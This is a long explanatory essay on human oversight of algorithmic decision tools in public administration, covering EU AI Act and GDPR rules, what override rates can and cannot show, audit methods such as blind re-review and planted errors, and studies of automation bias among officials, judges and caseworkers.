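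- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improve the result of work a person has already completed, such as the style of a finished letter;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating an applicant's documents.

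A language model that reduces Ana's ten-page explanation to five lines is harder to classify. If the summary leaves out the sale of the car, Elena will probably refuse the allowance, so the summary will have determined the outcome, even though the provider could call it preparatory. The provider is the first to assess whether the exemption applies and must document that assessment, although it has a commercial interest in the answer. An authority that buys such a tool should therefore test its summaries against complete files before relying on the exemption.

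A system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it performs only a preparatory task. The fraud model profiles applicants because it uses their personal data to estimate how likely they are to have undeclared income. Its supplier cannot avoid Articles 14 and 26 by pointing out that the score comes early in the procedure or that an official signs the decision. This rule applies only to systems listed in Annex III, and most tax selection models seem to fall outside it.

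### The postponed start dates

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already regulates.

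The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that technical standards and national supervisory structures were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also softened Article 4, which originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff and now requires them to take measures to support its development. Article 26 separately requires supervisors to have the necessary competence and training, and the change to Article 4 makes this requirement more important.

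Article 111(2) of the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems placed on the market before the start date until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the Act as adopted in 2024 set a final compliance deadline of 2 August 2030. But the GDPR already applies, so an authority that waits until the AI Act requires supervision may be making unlawful automated decisions now.

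### What an override rate can prove

The share of errors that officials correct cannot exceed the number of times they override the system divided by the number of wrong proposals. If a system produces 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong, and officials override 10, they correct at most a tenth of the errors. Authorities often cite overrides to show that their officials really decide, but officials can override some proposals and still leave most errors uncorrected.

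Very different offices can have the same override rate. Each of the three offices below handles 1,000 files. The AI proposes to grant or refuse each one, and officials override 1 per cent of its proposals.

| | Wrong proposals | Overrides | Correct overrides | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Office B | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Office C | 100 | 10 | 0 | 110 |

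Officials in Office A found every mistake. In Office B they missed most of them, and in Office C they made matters worse by overriding 10 correct proposals. The override rate alone would not distinguish these offices. A low rate therefore proves nothing on its own, although it is a good reason to investigate. An audit of VioGén found that police officers followed the system's risk assessment in 95 per cent of cases. According to the EDPS, this may reflect justified trust, but it also raises doubts about how independently the officers judged.

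A high override rate does not prove that supervision is meaningful either, since officials may be correcting a bad system or interfering with a good one. The EDPS includes override frequency among its suggested indicators, but also says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until its flaws are corrected. An authority should not turn the indicator into a target, because if managers required Elena to override 5 per cent of proposals, she could do so by changing files at random.

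### Blind re-review and planted errors

To interpret an override rate, the authority needs an independent estimate of how many proposals were wrong. It can get one by giving a random sample of finished files to a second official who sees neither the system's proposal nor the first official's decision. The second official might simply agree as well if they saw either one.

In Office B, officials accepted 990 proposals, of which 90 were wrong. A tenth of the accepted files, or 99, would contain about nine errors. If the second reviewer found them, the authority could estimate that it had issued roughly 90 wrong decisions and start looking for a common cause. Finding no errors would be reassuring but not conclusive, because by a common statistical rule of thumb the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or about 30 of the 990 files.

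The EDPS also gives 10 per cent as an example of a sampling rate and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes. Positive outcomes matter because an approval can still grant too little money. The EDPS suggests recording and analysing every override, documenting how often supervisors disagree with each other, and establishing a procedure to settle these disagreements.

Disagreement between two officials does not show who was right. When the rule is clear, a third person can check the payslips to settle it. For the emergency fund, two careful officials might reach different answers about a boiler and an eviction, so the authority first needs to know how often officials disagree when neither uses the system. Blind review also cannot detect an error in data both officials use, such as an out-of-date entry for Ana's brother, unless one of them asks her.

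Sampling usually happens after the decision, and the EDPS points out that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. Sampling can therefore test case-level supervision but not replace it.

A more direct test is to plant errors. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode in which the system proposes, for example, an amount of aid that does not match a family's income and needs, and the official should notice and correct it. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a planted error in real work could go uncorrected and affect an actual decision. The EDPS is less restrictive and suggests introducing anomalies regularly whenever this would neither harm people nor affect the supervisors' performance.

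Officials who know they are in a test will probably look harder than usual, so AESIA's method measures what they can notice at their best. Putting an invented application in the ordinary queue would give a more realistic result, provided the software stopped any decision on it from taking effect. The authority should tell staff that such files exist and use the results to improve training and workloads. Otherwise, the tests will put more pressure on staff.

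### Giving reasons for agreement

If officials must give reasons only when they depart from the system's output, agreeing with it becomes easier than disagreeing. Sterz and colleagues warn that supervisors who have to file a report after each override may leave an output unchanged if they think they cannot explain the override well.

Override reports reduce the time an official has to review each file. Suppose Elena has seven hours for 40 files, four of the proposals are wrong, and each override requires a 15-minute report. If she corrects all four, the reports take an hour and leave her nine minutes per file. A colleague who accepts every proposal has 10.5 minutes per file, or can go home an hour earlier. Elena therefore looks slower in the statistics, even though she does better work.

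A short note in every file would remove most of this difference. If each note took a minute, the notes would take 40 minutes a day, leaving 9.5 minutes per file whether or not the official agreed. This would slow the work, so the authority might limit the requirement to refusals and a random sample of approvals. It should still ask for a fuller explanation of unusual overrides, but only after making sure that officials also leave some evidence when they agree.

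The note has to contain something that another person can check. An official could write "I have reviewed the file and agree" for 400 files without opening any of them. "Twelve payslips of €1,050; annual income €12,600; program used €14,700; allowance granted" shows what Elena looked at and where she found the mistake. The note is evidence of what the official did, whereas the statement of reasons that Ana receives justifies the outcome and can be drafted by a program.

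The timing of the record matters too. The EDPS suggests that, where the task is not urgent, officials could give their own decision before seeing the system's. AESIA wants the system to record both its own proposal and the person's final action. Together, these would show the official's first decision, the system's proposal and the final action in order. If Elena first wrote "grant", then saw a proposed refusal and changed her answer without adding any new fact, a reviewer would have good reason to ask why. If she changed it because the system had found a second payslip, the system had helped her.

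Such records can help an authority prove that its decisions are not solely automated. The ICO tells organisations to record how a person took part. Under the EU guidelines that the AEPD quotes, an organisation should also record in its data protection impact assessment how much people are involved and at what stage. That assessment describes the planned procedure, so only the individual file can show whether Elena followed it in Ana's case.

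### Who answers for a supervised mistake

If Elena approves a wrong refusal, the administration, not Elena or the software company, answers to Ana for it. It is harder to say who is at fault inside the organisation. In its guide, AESIA first places final responsibility with the people in charge of the system at the provider and the deployer, but later with the people who interact with the system and take the final decision. Both can be true, but the second statement is unfair if the authority has not given those people what they need.

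Sterz and colleagues offer a better way to divide the blame. They hold people morally responsible for an outcome if they could affect it, knew enough about the situation, and controlled their own actions. Several people can meet this test at once. If Elena had 36 seconds and a screen that showed only "not eligible", she could hardly have known that the income was wrong, and more of the responsibility belongs to the manager who set the workload. If she had ten minutes and the payslips in front of her but clicked "approve all", she shares the responsibility. Sterz and colleagues caution against using this moral test as a legal definition. But if the administration tries to recover compensation from Elena, an impossible workload should count against a finding of gross negligence.

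Supervisors seem to sense whether their role is meaningful. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. If an authority reduces supervision to a signature, its supervisors may therefore not feel the responsibility that the signature was meant to create.

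The EDPS warns against using supervisors as scapegoats and recommends analysing the underlying causes of each failure. After a wrong refusal, the authority would ask why Elena missed the error, but also why the screen did not show the calculation and why nobody had tested the program on salaries paid in twelve instalments. The EDPS also wants supervisors to be able to pause the whole system, without fear of reprisals, when they suspect a general fault. If Elena found the multiplication by 14 in Luis's file, she could hold back every pending refusal in the same income band until a programmer had corrected the code.

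## How officials behave when a system advises them

An official with the authority, the time and the complete file may still accept advice that the file contradicts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms of this automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. Elena would do this if she stopped Ana's payments because of a flag, even though the contract for the sale of the car was in the file. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a tool make mistakes ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are.

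Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it matches what one already believes, and an overall override rate can hide it. Suppose Elena receives 200 fraud flags, 100 for applicants with Spanish surnames and 100 for applicants with foreign ones, and the same share of flags is wrong in each group. She dismisses 60 of the flags on Spanish surnames and 20 of the flags on foreign surnames. Her overall override rate is 40 per cent, so she doesn't seem to trust the model too much, but she is three times as likely to dismiss a flag when the applicant has a Spanish surname. The authority would notice this only if it calculated the rate for each group.

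### Experiments with volunteers and professionals

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for both tendencies in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people trust machines too much, they should follow the algorithm more often than the expert. This did not happen in any of the experiments, which involved 605 citizens, another 904 citizens, and 1,345 civil servants.

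The 904 citizens did show selective adherence, following a prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but they could not confirm it because they had not tested civil servants before the scandal.

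This design measures automation bias by comparing how people respond to predictions from a machine and from an expert, so someone who accepts every prediction without thinking, whatever its source, shows no bias. The results are therefore good evidence that people do not defer more to machines than to experts, but weaker evidence that they check the machines' predictions.

In *'Just like I thought'*, researchers gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their intuitive professional judgement. This protects people when the system is wrong and the officer is right. But a fair system will do little to correct a biased officer, who will reject the recommendations that challenge the bias.

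American researchers have mostly tested lay volunteers on predictions about defendants, work that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review in *Man and Machine* (2026). In a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. Ben Green and Yiling Chen, also in 2019, found that participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but much less accurately than the score alone. Seeing the score reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race.

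In a later experiment, from 2021, Green and Chen asked 2,140 lay participants to make decisions instead of predictions. The participants decided whether to detain defendants before trial or whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Those who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty. A score can therefore change the standard an official applies, even if the score is accurate and the official never defers to it. In Ana's office, a prominent fraud score might make Elena demand more proof from everyone.

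The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany AI recommendations on whom to hire or lend to. Some recommendations came from an AI that discriminated by gender, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override the AI.

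Later field data from Denmark are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at the country's largest job portal handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a recruiter could look at a list of candidates recommended by AI or skip it and search the database directly. The recruiters' own searches produced more equal results for men and women than the AI's lists. Results were most equal when recruiters looked at the AI's list and then searched for more candidates themselves.

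The two studies are compatible. The Danish recruiters chose when to consult the AI, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the jobs where they used it may have differed from the start from those where they didn't. The portal also hid each candidate's name, photograph and gender, which left less room for a recruiter's prejudice, and recruiters could add people the AI had left out. Neither study involved public officials, and an official who can only accept or reject a proposed refusal cannot correct the system's selection in this way.

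### Judges with and without a risk score

Laboratory volunteers have nothing at stake, so trials with working judges deserve more weight. In two American trials, judges received a score called the Public Safety Assessment for a random half of the decisions. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these estimates into a recommendation on whether to release the defendant without cash bail.

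Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Shin and colleagues (*Triage Score*, 2026) later reported on 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah. The percentages below are calculated from figures in the two papers, and "released" means released without cash bail.

| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
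|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge released when the recommendation was release | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Judge released when the recommendation was against release | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

The judges did not defer to the score. In Utah, they required bail from 72 per cent of the people it recommended releasing. In Dane County, they released almost half of the people it recommended bail for.

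The trial's table shows that judges who had not seen the score's recommendation agreed with it 70 per cent of the time. Showing it to them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Without the comparison group, an observer could easily have concluded that the score was guiding seven decisions in ten. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead give 70 per cent as the rate at which judges who received the score followed it.

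It is harder to establish whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe what people the judge did not release would have done if released. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose each half of a trial contains 1,000 people. Without the score, judges release 600 people who then commit no crime, and with it they release 620. Because people were assigned at random, both halves should contain about the same number who would commit no crime if released. The judges who saw the score therefore demanded bail unnecessarily from about 20 fewer people, although nobody can identify those 20.

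Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judges' error rate for any of the three outcomes. The score also did not clearly help judges decide when to depart from it. But a system that applied the recommendations automatically would have demanded bail unnecessarily from considerably more people than the judges did.

The Utah judges worked only from documents: the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement and any criminal records they looked up. They were much harsher than the score, and seeing it made them somewhat more lenient. Imai and colleagues argue that whether this is an improvement depends partly on values. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone, but not whether bail would prevent it. Two defendants may each have a 40 per cent chance of rearrest if released. Bail might reduce that to 10 per cent for one and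 make no difference to the other. A judge could release the second defendant despite a "high risk" label without misjudging the risk.

The researchers compared decisions made with and without the score under many weightings of crime, bail and unnecessary detention. The more harm they attributed to cash bail, the more often the decisions made with the score were better. Under other weightings, the data were inconclusive.

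Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They also cite a study of sentencing in Virginia, where the recommendations influenced judges less over time. Judges there were more lenient than the advice toward some defendants, depending on age, employment or marital status. But they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences than the advice implied, so overrides can introduce the unequal treatment they are supposed to prevent.

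These findings come overwhelmingly from the United States, and judges are unusual supervisors. They have secure posts and decide in public, and nobody ranks them by how often they agree with a program. We should not expect the same independence from an employment adviser whose manager discourages overrides.

### What the Spanish and Polish rates can show

European authorities report far fewer overrides than the American trials, but they have no comparison group.

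| Tool | Outputs changed by staff | Source of the figure | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, police risk levels in gender violence cases | About 5% | External audit by the Eticas Foundation, 2022 | Whether officers would have chosen the same level unaided |
| RisCanvi, risk levels for prisoners in Catalonia | About 3% | Catalan authorities | How far staff shaped the score by answering its questions |
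| Profiling of unemployed people in Poland | 0.58% | Polish labour ministry | How many of the unchanged profiles were wrong |

VioGén calculates a risk level from a form that a police officer completes after a woman reports violence. In the version that Eticas examined, officers could raise the level but not lower it. They kept the calculated level in 95 per cent of cases, but that figure includes any cases in which they thought the level was too high. Eticas had no access to the system's internal data, so it could not check the kept levels against what later happened to the women.

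The Dane County figures show why the missing comparison matters. Officers' 95 per cent agreement with VioGén could mean that the system changed about five decisions in 100, if officers working alone would have chosen its level in 90 of those cases, or about 35, if they would have chosen it in only 60.

The Interior Ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. It removed the lowest category, for cases with no appreciable risk, so every active case now has at least a low risk level. An officer who accepts the output without thinking can no longer leave a woman with no recognised risk, which reduces the harm from that kind of uncritical agreement but does not make the officer's judgement more independent. The 95 per cent figure predates the change.

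Agreement with RisCanvi is difficult to interpret because the prison's own psychologists, educators and other staff supply many of the answers from which it calculates a prisoner's risk level. Several of the questions require judgement, so a psychologist who believes that a prisoner is dangerous can express that view in the answers and will then have no reason to change the result. The risk level is also only one factor in a decision about leave, so a prison board or a judge may decide against it without anyone recording an override.

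The quality of the tool alone can hardly explain such a low rate in Poland. Advisers changed the profiles of about 58 in every 10,000 job seekers, so they could have caught every mistake only if the system was wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Workloads and managers who prohibited overrides are a more likely explanation. But an adviser who wanted a different result could also have recorded an answer differently during the interview, which the ministry's statistics would have counted as agreement.

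Two EU data protection laws govern the three tools. The Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) applies when police process personal data to prevent or investigate crime. It also covers the execution of criminal penalties, and therefore prison tools such as RisCanvi. Spain implemented the directive through Organic Law 7/2021. The Polish employment offices came under the GDPR when it began to apply in 2018.

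Article 11 of the directive resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and guarantees at least human intervention. A low VioGén level can significantly affect a woman, because the police use the level to choose protective measures. If an officer always accepts the level, there is a serious argument that Article 11 applies. The SCHUFA judgment interpreted the GDPR, not the directive, but a court could well apply the same reasoning to a police score.

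### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

The best field evidence that staff can compensate for a system's errors comes from a technical fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child protection hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. The workers decided whether the county should investigate the family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the screen marked an investigation as "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

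The county later discovered that some data had reached the model incorrectly, often as zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both versions. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced, all of them calls on which workers had a real choice.

The workers took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. Among calls that a correctly calculated score would have marked for mandatory investigation, they investigated 58 per cent before the tool was introduced and 71 per cent afterwards. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls that the screen marked as mandatory, but 57 per cent of those that the correct score would not have marked that way.

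Workers did even better when the displayed score was too low. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the calls that should have had a higher score and about 30 per cent of the others. The results largely supported their decisions. The county opened a case to provide services for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

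De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons. The workers still had the caller's account and the county's records, which contained the correct information where the model had received zeros. They had also learned to assess calls before the score existed, so new staff who had always worked with a score might not do as well.

The study was not a randomised trial, and most of the errors in the scores were small. The workers probably did not know the system was faulty, since they saw only a score and not the data behind it. They may have just given more weight to what the caller told them. That would have protected children as well as recognising the fault, but it would not have led anybody to report it. An authority that relies on its staff to correct individual cases therefore still needs somebody to test the system.

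People may also correct errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing recommendations in Maryland that contained human mistakes. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

### Explanations, training and the order of work

Explaining a system's recommendations is the most popular remedy for poor supervision, but the results have been disappointing. Explanations made no difference to the Dutch police officers' trust in the recommendations. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, they made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that explanations might have helped the Allegheny workers find the fault, but might also have persuaded them to trust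 a neat summary instead of opening the records.

Evidence on training is more promising but still indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the US Military Academy with the general public and finds less automation bias in the military group. It suggests that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the risk. But the comparison was not randomized, so the military group may have differed from the public before any training. The study also finds that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. A course that only gives examples of AI failures might therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

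Experience does not always help. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI and performed worse than inexperienced colleagues when given a better one. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Improving a system may therefore make officials less attentive to its remaining errors.

The findings on workload are fairly consistent, although most come from cockpits, hospitals and control rooms. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithmic decision support and responsibility in organisations, cites research in which reducing people's mental load reduced this bias. People who expect to answer for their decisions tend to examine them more thoroughly and use more information. This helps supervision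 only if officials have to answer for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing with it.

Monotony is a separate problem from pressure. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Although the tutors were required to comment on only five conversations a week, they found the work repetitive and could not see whether their comments changed anything.

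The researchers then added a filter and a sharing function to the interface. The filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more stimulating, and the sharing function gave them a welcome sense of working with colleagues. Tutors still doubted whether their comments mattered. The group was too small for firm conclusions, but officials in a benefits office could easily have the same doubt. If Elena corrects the multiplication by 14 in file after file and the program never changes, she has good reason to think that reporting it is pointless.

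Asking people to decide before they see the advice has stronger experimental support. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think first. Participants either gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, had to wait for the AI's answer, or saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. Participants liked them less, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most.

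Having officials decide before they see the system's advice, as a remedy for automation bias, risks making selective adherence worse. An officer who has already written "low risk" may treat a matching score as confirmation and dismiss one that differs. The Danish recruiters who looked at the AI's list first and then searched for themselves produced the most balanced lists. For Ana's allowance, which depends on her income, deciding first seems sensible because a payslip can settle any disagreement. For a risk assessment, the authority should at least require a reason whenever the official's view and the score differ, whichever one is followed.

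A system can also limit what the supervisor may do. In *Don't blame me*, 274 volunteers watched a simulated delivery drone and had up to seven seconds to choose an action when it got into difficulty. The system left six, four, two or one of the actions available. In the first nine emergencies, the correct action was always among them. Leaving two actions did not make people significantly more accurate than leaving six. Accuracy rose only when one action remained, and participants left with one action also felt less responsible when the drone crashed.

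In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants could always reject all the available actions, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions across the experiment. A "reject" button is not much of a choice if it offers no way to solve the problem, and the same is true for an official who can refuse to approve a proposal but cannot replace it with the right one.

### Green's case against relying on supervisors

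Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen, thinks that results like these undermine the usual legal approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. His argument has four steps:

1. Governments allow public bodies to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
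2. People cannot reliably perform this oversight. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and judge poorly which is which.
3. The condition therefore gives a false sense of security. It makes flawed tools look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors blame the official who signed.
4. Agencies should have to prove that a tool is appropriate, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use it.

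The premise in step 1 describes much of the law accurately. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision in which an official is really involved, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Treating oversight as the only condition is less fair, because the AI Act also requires accuracy and documentation, and the GDPR requires a legal basis and an impact assessment. The argument is strongest against an authority that answers every criticism of a tool by saying that a person makes the final decision.

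Step 2 is an empirical claim, and it depends heavily on the word "reliably". The American judges did not defer to the score, but the Dane County results are consistent with Green's further claim that people are bad at choosing *when* to depart from advice. The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports him more directly, because professionals failed to prevent discrimination that the researchers had built into the system.

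The strongest evidence against this premise comes from Allegheny County, where trained workers with access to independent information often reached a sound decision despite a wrong score, even when disagreement required a supervisor's approval. Dane County also counts partly against Green, because the judges avoided many of the unnecessary bail decisions that the tool alone would have produced. Oversight seems to work in some jobs and fail in others, and nobody can tell which from a rule that merely requires it. The evidence supports this narrower claim better than the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms.

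The narrower claim is enough to support most of step 3. An authority that has not tested its supervisors does not know whether it resembles Allegheny County or the Polish employment offices. In Poland, the system looked like decision support because advisers had the formal power to change a profile, but they almost never did. However, no experiment has measured whether oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse tools than they otherwise would. Without such rules, some authorities might use the same tools with no officials involved. Green's conclusion that the rules do more harm than good is a reasonable political judgement, but the studies of individual supervisors cannot prove it.

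His alternative shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works as claimed. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

For the fraud model in Ana's region, the government might give officials old files with known outcomes, including some that the model scored wrongly. It would show officials the score for only some of the files and compare their mistakes with and without it. If officials corrected 70 of 100 wrong flags, the government would have to explain why the remaining 30 were acceptable. If they corrected five, it could not present their signatures as a safeguard.

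Officials may be more careful in such a test than after a year of repetitive work. The staff may also change, which matters if the Allegheny workers succeeded because they had learned the job without a score. A small town council could hardly run a trial with thousands of cases, so it would need evidence from a larger authority with similar staff and files. Testing would also have to continue after the system came into use, since an improved model can make its supervisors less attentive.

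Another advantage of Green's approach is that it tests whether the tool is worth having. In Dane County, the judges prevented harm that the recommendations would have caused on their own, so the arrangement might have passed a test of oversight alone. But the judges made about as many mistakes with the score as without it, so under Green's proposal the county would have had to explain what the score was for.
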